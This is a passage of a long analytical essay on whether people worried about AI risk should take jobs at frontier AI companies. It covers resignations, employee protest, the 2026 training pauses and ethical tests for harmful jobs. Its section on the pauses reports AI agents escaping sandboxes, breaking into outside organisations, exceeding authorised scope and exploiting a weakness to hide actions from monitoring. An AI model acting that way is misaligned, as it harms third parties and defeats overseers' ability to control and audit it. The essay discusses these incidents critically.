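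Jacob Coxon's departure attracted more attention than any of these. He had worked on main training runs for three years, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. When he resigned on 8 September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic understood the danger but believed it had to win the race itself because nobody else would act responsibly. He reported no particular abuse, and told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but feared the race would make it do so later.

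Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares but kept his OpenAI shares. At Stanford in November he called them "blood money" and said he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the following day. In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew when the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown. Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, citing safety concerns as the main reason. The Israeli business paper Globes linked this decision to Coxon in *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), but accepted that OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway.

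People who quit earlier had given similar warnings. This time, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, important people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here", as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported, and Samuel Marks recommended the thread to his readers. The resignation drew attention to the warning, and their support made it believable when Anthropic's critics would otherwise have had only the word of a 27-year-old who had been there for four months.

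The effect on the companies is harder to see. On 19 November Coxon stood with protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters as its shares began trading after a record stock market launch. The protesters wanted a ban on models that can build their own successors. By then Coxon was saying that only political action would slow the companies down, so he evidently didn't think his resignation had.

Another former employee tried to persuade his colleagues instead of the public. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains why he left Anthropic after almost two years, when he was leading a research infrastructure team. He recalls that the company first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable. Staff who believed that Anthropic would do more good than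 its rivals had an altruistic reason to keep it in front, and Zarkesh was disturbed by how hard it was to justify any decision that might make it fall behind.

杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* that Zarkesh realised only after leaving how far this reasoning had shaped his judgement. This resembles Hirschman's trap and is evidence against the idea that insiders can be relied on to object when they should. But Zarkesh has his own reasons to think he was right to leave. He also credits Anthropic with inviting outside evaluators and delaying the main training run of its next model.

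### Objecting from inside

The best-known case of employees changing a technology company's decision by speaking up happened at Google in 2018. Google had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Around 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

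The signers made up only about 5% of Google's workforce, but giving in cost the company little. The contract was reportedly worth $9 million to begin with, and Google's annual revenue was over $100 billion. The Pentagon continued the programme and got its software from other contractors, including Palantir. The staff changed Google's conduct for nearly seven years, until the company removed the promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025.

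Employees have far more power when nearly all of them threaten to leave at once. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he returned within five days. But they were defending their chief executive, and many stood to gain from a coming share sale, so they might not do the same over a safety dispute.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* at its launch, and companies endorsed it too. The number of signers was large for the industry but a modest share of its staff. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees by the time of its stock market filing, according to Sukheja in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. If every signer had worked there, they would have made up only about a fifth of the company.

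Companies can endorse a general call for restraint because they agree with it, or because it requires nothing of them until somebody names a model they have to delay. In September Dario Amodei published an essay with almost the same title as the letter, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and promised outside evaluators more access to Anthropic. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. A summer of security incidents and Coxon's resignation came between the letter and these promises, so it's impossible to say how much the letter contributed.

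People can also lose their jobs for objecting. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they accused the company of punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

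Outsiders can't tell who is right. The podcast host Rob Wiblin found OpenAI's explanation suspicious because the company gave each of the three different, weak reasons in simultaneous meetings. He also acknowledged reports that the firings began with a leak investigation (Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the affair to cut ties with METR. That doesn't seem to have happened. METR published criticisms of OpenAI's internal security later in October, and by mid-November OpenAI had what Zvi, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded" evaluators. Publicity about the firings may have protected that arrangement, or OpenAI may never have meant to end it.

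Wiblin thinks pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort people have put in. He credits this partly to employees who want to do the right thing, and partly to companies' fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys and leave. His organisation, 80,000 Hours, was less hopeful in its 2024 careers guide. It said internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations probably make no difference in many cases and can backfire. It also advised readers not to take a job mainly to change a company's culture.

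One of Wiblin's recent examples fits both views. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt to training a dangerous model. The Secretary would have to prove to a single federal court that the risk was imminent, and prove it again every 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state laws on AI safety. After fierce public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about the states. According to Wiblin, it seemed willing to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not stop training.

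Google gave up a small contract, OpenAI gave up its gag on former staff, and Anthropic made concessions on the less important powers. All three companies could keep doing what mattered most to them. There is some evidence that an employee who joins a company can win concessions like these, but very little that she can stop a frontier model her managers want to build.

Someone who declines a job can use voice too. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He claims that once a few candidates have done this, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. Nobody seems to have checked this independently, and Amodei obviously benefits if people believe it. But giving a reason addresses Hirschman's worry that a company can't learn from exit alone why people left. If the engineer refuses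 the chatbot job without giving a reason, the recruiter may conclude that the salary was too low, and she could prevent that with just an email.

### What caused the pauses of 2026?

AI companies stopped some work in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI's first pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic described its own pause in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a release.

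| Company and date | What stopped | What came before | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July | Both went ahead |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models breached three outside organisations during tests | It reported strengthening its safeguards |
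| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model got limited internet access | Work resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November |

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI also cut off internet access before resuming training. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production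 safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research hadn't verified this.

These events are weak evidence that employee pressure works. A company whose agents have just broken into another business has plenty of other reasons to pause, including lawsuits and nervous customers. If worried staff were the main cause, Anthropic should have paused sooner than OpenAI, since Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger better. But both companies paused after incidents with their own models. Better evidence would be a pause that staff demanded before anything went wrong, or a case where two companies had similar incidents and only the one whose staff protested paused for long.

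Employees may still have influenced how the companies responded. Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and an honest investigation makes it harder for managers to downplay an incident. This kind of influence rarely becomes public, so the record probably undercounts successful objections. It also omits objections that managers ignored and that never became public.

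Even a small influence over a pause could matter more than refusing a job. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If they had delayed dangerous AI by that long, an employee who raised the chance of such pauses by half a percentage point would have added an expected delay of three hours. That would offset the most that the engineer's chatbot work was likely to speed up dangerous AI. But each pause covered only part of one company's work while its rivals carried on. If the real delay was five days, she would need to raise the chance by 2.5 percentage points to add the same three hours. A senior safety researcher might manage that, but someone who writes chatbot features probably couldn't.

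### If one company stopped for good

In their LessWrong argument, Ben and Neel also disagreed about what would happen if Anthropic alone shut down. Neel thought its rivals would continue, while Ben expected a public shock that would frighten even the rivals' employees.

Ben's plan could be the better choice even if the shock is unlikely. In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe was 30% if Anthropic left the race and 27% if it stayed, before counting any extra speed from its competition. Suppose a shutdown had some chance of producing enforced limits on the whole industry, and those limits would cut the risk to 10%. Stopping would then be better if that chance were above 15%. If Anthropic's presence also made its rivals faster, and this added two points to the risk of staying, a chance above 5% would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they show that Neel needs more than the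 claim that rivals would probably continue.

Zarkesh gives a reason to think Anthropic's rivals would continue more slowly if it shut down. By 杨's account, Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's push at the frontier sped up the whole race, and that competition with it may have led OpenAI and Google to focus more on AI that improves itself. He also suspects that it helped Chinese developers, who can train their models on the answers of stronger ones. A shutdown would remove those pressures. But cloud providers could rent Anthropic's chips to its competitors within weeks, and those competitors would offer jobs to most of its staff.

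Ben asked when anyone had last closed a multibillion-dollar business for ethical reasons. The pharmacy chain CVS came fairly close in 2014, when it stopped selling cigarettes and gave up about $2 billion a year in sales. Its main rival, Walgreens, kept selling them. CVS's own researchers later found that cigarette purchases fell by about 1% in states where it had a large market share. So stopping helped a little, although most smokers bought their cigarettes elsewhere.

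Facial recognition is a more encouraging example. In June 2020 IBM said it would no longer sell general-purpose facial recognition. Within days Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to the police until there was a federal law governing the technology. Clearview AI, which had much less of a reputation to protect, kept selling to the police. But the three companies that pulled back were under pressure from protests over police violence at the time, and none of them was giving up a large part of its business.

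Coxon's resignation shows that one person can hold the public's attention for weeks, and a company shutting down would hold it for much longer. But the attention led to no binding limit on the companies that autumn. OpenAI resumed training within weeks, and both it and Anthropic had released stronger models by mid-November. Ben could answer that a resignation does a company almost no harm, while a shutdown would show that people with a fortune to lose believed their own warnings.

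Finding out whether Ben or Neel is right would require observing a stop that lasted months, cost the company a lot of money and didn't follow an accident. If Ben is right, employees at rival companies would start refusing work, and legislators would pass limits they had previously rejected. If Neel is right, the rivals would hire the company's staff, take over its chips and customers, and keep to their release dates. Internal documents obtained by a court or parliament could also help, because they would show whether rival executives had treated the stop as a warning or an opportunity.

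Anthropic may soon provide a partial test. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* reports that around the start of December Amodei announced the company would slow parts of its next model's development for safety reasons. If OpenAI and Google delay their own next models, and no new incident explains the delay, that would be some evidence that restraint can spread. If they bring their releases forward, Neel's view would look stronger. Neither result would be conclusive, because a company that slows down while still expecting to compete has given up much less than one that shuts down.

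## Which jobs and conditions does each view allow?

The engineer has to answer the recruiter long before anyone learns whether one company's restraint leads its rivals to show restraint too. Some rules from people who have faced similar offers, or advised those who did, are specific enough for her to use.

### Eleven answers from 2023

The anonymous remarks quoted so far come from a 2023 survey by 80,000 Hours. Only 11 of the 22 people invited answered, and the organisation picked people it knew disagreed. The answers are also old; one respondent seems to have written before OpenAI released GPT-4. The remarks are useful as a list of possible rules, but they can't show how common each opinion is.

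Two respondents came close to banning any published advance. One would accept capabilities research only in private, and only by a team able to notice that its own system was unsafe. They distrusted teams that promise to become secretive later, because those teams publish enough in the meantime for competitors to follow. The other respondent advised taking a job only at a company that doesn't push the frontier, and getting a clear statement that its research will always stay closed. This second rule excludes the chatbot job, but the first doesn't clearly exclude it, because a chatbot feature reveals no research secrets.

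Three more were against capabilities work by default but allowed exceptions. One said only that some of it is worth doing if it brings a big benefit of another kind. Another wanted people to avoid work that removes the main obstacles to human-level AI, but told students not to worry, since most student projects matter very little. The third thought the choice matters most for very talented people, because each one who picks safety over capabilities slows the dangerous work and speeds up the useful work. They also told applicants to judge the team as well as the company, since some heavily criticised companies have teams that care about alignment, and some companies that constantly talk about safety have large teams accelerating AI.

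Four respondents would let people who worry about AI take capabilities jobs under certain conditions, most of which concern the worker. One thought junior staff usually gain enough skill to outweigh the harm they do, and suggested asking for a place on a safety team before assuming that a capabilities job is the only option. Another set the condition that the worker keep friends who share the worry about AI. A third recommended spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well and the rest on questioning what the company does, because managers listen more to strong performers.

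The fourth respondent, who set the most exact condition, thought the outcome depends mainly on whether the first few companies to build transformative AI can deal with each other honestly enough to agree on rules. On this view, a capabilities job at a large company is worthwhile if the worker can, without deception, make one company 1% less inclined to expect betrayal by another, while 0.1% might be too little. Nobody could measure such an effect. The respondent's more usable rule, which would probably exclude most applicants, is that people who can't judge their influence on these relationships should stay out of capabilities research altogether.

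The last two respondents found the labels themselves unhelpful. One wanted people to pursue safety methods that are mixed up with capabilities, because a complete solution will need them. The other pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds a six-thousandth to the field. That share of a year's progress is about an hour and a half, within the range of 40 minutes to three hours estimated earlier for the chatbot engineer. The respondent thought a worried person's influence on colleagues could easily outweigh that, but didn't extend the argument to whole companies or large funders, whose choices aren't small. This respondent also warned that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides evidence of a later problem.

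### A test for harmful jobs

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill co-wrote, has a more systematic procedure. It starts from a presumption against any career that directly causes significant harm, then gives three steps for deciding whether a particular job is an exception.

1. Are the total benefits larger than the harms, including hidden harms such as damage to your character or to the reputation of people you work with? If not, refuse.
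2. Are the benefits about 100 times larger, and are you very confident of that? If so, they plausibly outweigh any moral rule the job would break. Someone with more consequentialist views might accept 10 times, and someone with more deontological views might require 1,000.
3. If the benefits are larger but fall short of that, would you be harming people as a means to your goal, harming them without their consent, exploiting them, or taking part in an injustice? If so, it's probably best to refuse.

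The worked example is a financier who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 to a charity that prevents malaria. The organisation estimates that the donation does as much good as giving $4 million to random Americans, and that the job does at most about $70,000 of harm. The benefits are then 57 times the harms, which still isn't enough to skip the third step.

The earlier invented figures show how demanding this is for AI. If a year's delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, the engineer adds about 0.00034 points by speeding up AI by three hours. To reach the 100-fold threshold, her donations would have to lower the risk by 0.034 points, as much as 17 of the hands-on safety workers in the earlier example. If they did as much good as one such worker, the benefits would be about six times the harms. She would then reach the third step, where the problem is that the public never consented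 to the extra risk. But the authors think benefits of two to five times the harms may be enough when the harm is only a side effect, so she would have to use her own judgement.

This procedure uses both outcome-based and rule-based reasons. The first step concerns only outcomes, and the last uses the deontologist's usual questions about means and consent. The second lets a large enough benefit override those concerns, which most deontologists also accept at some point. 80,000 Hours suggests that consequentialists can treat favourable answers in the last step as signs that the hidden harms are small. It also cites a survey of 931 philosophers in which about 26% leaned towards deontology and 24% towards consequentialism. Because opinion is so divided, it thinks even a convinced consequentialist should allow for the chance of being wrong.

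80,000 Hours' rule of thumb against work whose main effect is to speed up AI development combines the two views differently. Like other rules, it tells people to refuse a whole class of jobs without making a fresh estimate each time. But it defines that class by the work's effects, and it applies only until somebody works out how to build transformative AI safely. In its careers guide, the organisation exempts safety research, information security, the design of release policies and some governance work. It also exempts applicants who thoroughly trust the company's leadership.

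The test and the guide can conflict. The safety role in the earlier example did only 1.8 times as much good as harm, which is below even the lenient threshold for side effects, yet the guide describes some safety roles as among the best jobs available. The test was probably designed for cases like that of a financier who harms one group of people and helps another. An alignment researcher endangers the same people she protects, and a smaller margin seems acceptable when nobody is sacrificed for anybody else.

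The guide's conditions still matter after an engineer accepts a safety role. The guide warns employees to watch for changes to their role, and reports that companies have suggested other jobs to people who applied to work on catastrophic risks. The engineer could ask for her duties in writing and decide beforehand that a move to product work would be a reason to resign.

### The case for refusing every job

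In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, the 2025 essay that always answers "No", Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejects most of the exceptions above. He disagrees with the survey respondent who thought a junior job was worth it for the skills. He argues that these companies hire so selectively that anyone who gets a research offer is probably good enough to do useful research elsewhere, and that high turnover and little mentoring make the companies poor places to learn.

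He has more sympathy for the idea that somebody should be inside the company to blow the whistle. But the most secret results will go to senior staff, some of whom already say in private that they would do so, so a newcomer adds little. A whistleblower also gets only one chance, since the company will keep them away from sensitive work afterwards. There may never be an obvious moment to act, and someone waiting for evidence that would convince a legislator could wait too long.

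These are strong reasons against joining as a junior employee in the hope of raising the alarm. They are weaker reasons against joining as a senior researcher, who would have the access, and they barely apply to a security engineer who keeps a model from being stolen. Rogero's refusal also depends on the employer. He has written elsewhere that he supports many kinds of alignment work and expects a good deal of it to advance capabilities very little, so his "No" to an alignment job at a frontier company could become "Yes" if a non-profit offered the same research.

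Someone who wants a firm rule but distrusts her own estimates could use the one proposed in *Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic*, which is to refuse any job that is illegal or that the law would forbid if people understood what it involved. The paper's author expects that people who understood the trade-offs in building very powerful AI would prohibit it. The rule is attractive because it applies to everyone, whatever they think of their employer. But no legislature has considered the question with the understanding the rule requires, so she has to guess what an informed public would decide, and people tend to guess that the public would agree with them. The author also admits that a ban on harmful work could stop closely related work that does good.

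### Carlsmith's reasons for going to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith has written the fullest first-person account of joining an AI developer despite the danger. He moved to Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he mostly studied risks from advanced AI. He puts the chance of catastrophe in double digits and thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in causing one. He doesn't believe any developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence, or that medical and economic benefits justify building it now. He thinks the only reason that could justify trying is that somebody else may build it first.

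Carlsmith expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. The company could share alarming evidence about its models or support good regulation, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this comparison can mislead, because without Anthropic its staff would be doing something else, perhaps something better. He also distrusts any story in which Anthropic does the right thing even though doing so cripples its business.

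But he doesn't think his own choice depends on the company's overall effect. An employee normally adds to whatever the employer is doing, so joining a harmful organisation is usually harmful. A particular person's work can still counteract the harm, though. He knows people doing safety work at companies he considers more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there.

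*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* relies on an intuition, rather than an argument, about whether a moral rule forbids the work. It seems to Carlsmith both good and permissible for people such as Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez to work on safety at Anthropic. A critic who doesn't share that intuition has no reason to change their mind. The reasoning is also of little use to the engineer. Chatbot features further the company's aims, so she could follow Carlsmith only if she thought the company offering her the job, whether Anthropic or another, was good for the world overall.

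Even Carlsmith's work on Claude's written specification might not lower the risk much, because a dangerous AI would probably disobey its specification. He has some sympathy with this objection. He thought the work was worth trying anyway, and he expected to learn a lot from seeing a frontier company up close after years of writing about such companies.

He settled his terms on public writing before he started. Anthropic must approve anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated. If the job prevents him from doing roughly the public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also plans to leave if he concludes that going was a mistake, and to keep his finances in a state that makes leaving easy.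 He thought the most likely reason for leaving would be finding more useful work elsewhere.

These are better conditions than most employees ask for. Outsiders can easily check the first by seeing whether Carlsmith keeps publishing, but the others depend on his own later judgement. Two careful people can also apply similar standards and reach different decisions. Jacob Coxon, whom Nolan quotes as saying that AI companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", shared much of Carlsmith's fear and left Anthropic after four months.

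Carlsmith also wrote that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally. In the replies collected with *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Michael Dickens asked what conditions would make that a good idea, which the post doesn't specify. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, had answered a similar question in an interview with Rob Wiblin, speaking only for himself. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs that it intended to. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask what stopping could achieve and whether governments and rivals would take it seriously. In the unclear cases, which may well be most of them, his answer depends on the same prediction that Ben and Neel disagreed about.

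Michaël Trazzi wondered whether investors would replace Dario Amodei if he tried. As Trazzi understood Anthropic's structure in late 2024, a trust controlled three of the five board seats, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers first. The company has since sold shares to the public, which gives many more people a financial interest in keeping it going.

Greg Colbourn, the bluntest critic, thought the post read like a complete justification for not working at Anthropic. He accused Carlsmith of ignoring an obvious alternative, which was to campaign for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed with Colbourn about which arguments were stronger.

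Colbourn overstates his case, because Carlsmith does discuss capability restraint at some length. Carlsmith supports restraint, but argues that a pause mainly gives time for safety research, which somebody has to do, and that people inside companies can promote restraint too. Colbourn does have a narrower point, because Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about what else he could have done, but declines to explain his thinking about it. He therefore doesn't show that the job was better than campaigning, and readers who want to follow his example have to make that comparison themselves.

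Another commenter asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported building it. He said he supported the right kind of global prohibition but had hesitated over the condition about public support, and might still sign. The exchange suggests that it is reasonable to ask anyone who takes such a job while hoping for restraint to back a specific proposal in public, since they may never back any if they wait for perfect wording.

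### Reading software built on someone else's model

Work further from the frontier raises a milder version of the same problem. In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (2023), the designer Andy Matuschak describes his attempt to deal with it. His crowdfunded research involves inventing new kinds of software for reading and learning. GPT-4 had shocked him, and he wouldn't have felt comfortable advancing AI capabilities himself. But he had ideas for reading software that would use a language model in the background, and he wasn't sure he should build it.

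People around him in San Francisco told him that he wasn't important enough for it to matter. He agreed that his direct effect was small, but he worried about the example he set. Young designers copy his work, and he depends on other people to turn his prototypes into products. Some of those people will found startups, attract investors and care less about the risks than he does. An estimate based on his own software's revenue leaves out these effects. He concluded that he should make an AI project public only if it offers a substantial benefit.

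His rule at first was that useful AI software is fine in low-risk areas like reading. He then asked what would happen if everybody followed it, and thought jobs might disappear faster than any society had coped with. The opposite rule, against inventing anything that displaces jobs, would have forbidden the steam engine. A sensible rule in between would depend on how fast people can retrain and how well governments support them, and nobody can predict that for a particular invention. So, to be cautious, he won't work on AI likely to displace jobs directly until the people who lose them are much better protected, even though this rules out self-driving cars that might save lives.

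Matuschak decided that the reading software was acceptable "for now". He promised to avoid hype, uncritical promotion of other people's AI systems, and anything that someone could directly turn into a weapon or that could cause a disastrous accident. He also planned to give the public some say before releasing an AI system, and to withdraw it if people decided he should. He would stop if he felt the work was corrupting him morally.

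An engineer building a tool like Elicit could readily adopt most of this list. She might add two conditions. The first is to prefer a model from a company that isn't at the frontier, if it works well enough, because a popular application could bring millions in fees to the company whose model it uses. Matuschak's essay doesn't discuss these fees. The second is to treat coding tools differently from reading tools, because AI researchers use coding tools to build the next model. Software for three friends, which Matuschak hardly worries about, needs neither condition.

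### Is buying a subscription different?

A subscriber also funds a frontier company, but a $20 monthly subscription adds only $240 a year. Suppose OpenAI's revenue is $40 billion a year, and each year's revenue brings dangerous AI four weeks closer. The subscriber's share of those four weeks is about a seventieth of a second.

On an outcome-based view, even an effect this small has to be multiplied by the number of people at risk. If a year's delay lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, losing a seventieth of a second adds about 0.04 expected deaths. According to an estimate in the harmful-job analysis, $50,000 given to a malaria charity saves about seven lives, so offsetting those expected deaths would cost roughly $260, slightly more than the subscription.

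These inputs are guesses, and changing them changes the answer. Much of the fee pays for running the model, which leaves less for training. If delay has no value, the payment does no harm. Still, someone who accepts figures like these shouldn't call the payment negligible. She could stop paying, donate the same amount to a good charity, or make sure that her use of the model does more good than the payment does harm. A researcher who uses the model to find safety flaws can probably meet that last condition easily.

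For a deontologist, the subscription looks less serious than the job. Kutz's rule applies to people who intend to do their part in a group's project, and a customer who wants help with her emails isn't trying to advance frontier AI. A stricter rule against giving these companies any support would forbid the subscription, but then it would be odd to exempt a firm that spends $1 million a year on the same models, about as much as 4,000 subscribers do. Campaigners who want a boycott would do better to start with such firms. An AI company would notice losing them, and a few firms could plausibly agree on terms for returning.

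### Five jobs and four stances

The strict rule in the table below forbids intentionally joining a project that may kill everyone, whatever good a person hopes to do there. The rule with exceptions is close to the 80,000 Hours rule of thumb. Under the last two stances, only outcomes matter. One assumes that each month of delay is valuable and that companies rarely change under pressure from staff. The other assumes that careful people can steer the companies they join.

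The views differ most on alignment research. A strict rule-follower could allow it if the researcher is free to report that a model is too dangerous to release, because she may then be doing something different from her colleagues. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* represents the worry that her methods mostly help the company sell its products. The chatbot engineer belongs in the row for product sales, since her features bring in customers and do little else. Security work, which isn't in the table, would rank above every other job at a frontier company under the last three stances.

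| Job | Strict rule | Rule with exceptions | Outcomes, worried about speed | Outcomes, hopeful about influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | No. The worker builds the dangerous system | No, unless the company is unusually trustworthy, because acceleration is the main effect | No. This brings dangerous AI nearer than any other job here | Sometimes, for a senior person at a careful company whose lead would restrain others |
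| Alignment research at a frontier company | Usually no. Possibly yes if she can report freely that a model is unsafe | Yes, if the role stays focused on safety and she is ready to leave | Only if the research needs inside access and does little to help sales | Yes. She has the strongest models and managers may listen to her |
| Selling a frontier company's products | No. The seller means to help the company grow | No, unless the company is unusually trustworthy, because the money funds more training | No, unless large donations to safety outweigh a small acceleration | Rarely. Sales staff have little say over safety |
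| Building an application on another company's model | Yes if the rule covers only building frontier AI, no if it covers paying for it | Yes in fields such as medicine or reading, with limits on hype | Yes if the fees are small and AI researchers won't use it to work faster | Yes if the product is useful, though it gives little influence over the frontier |
| Building an independent safety tool | Yes if the tool can show that a model is unfit for release, no if it only smooths the launch | Yes, because lowering risk is the main effect | Yes if it catches dangers that companies would otherwise miss or ignore | Yes. Outsiders gain evidence and companies gain a standard to copy |
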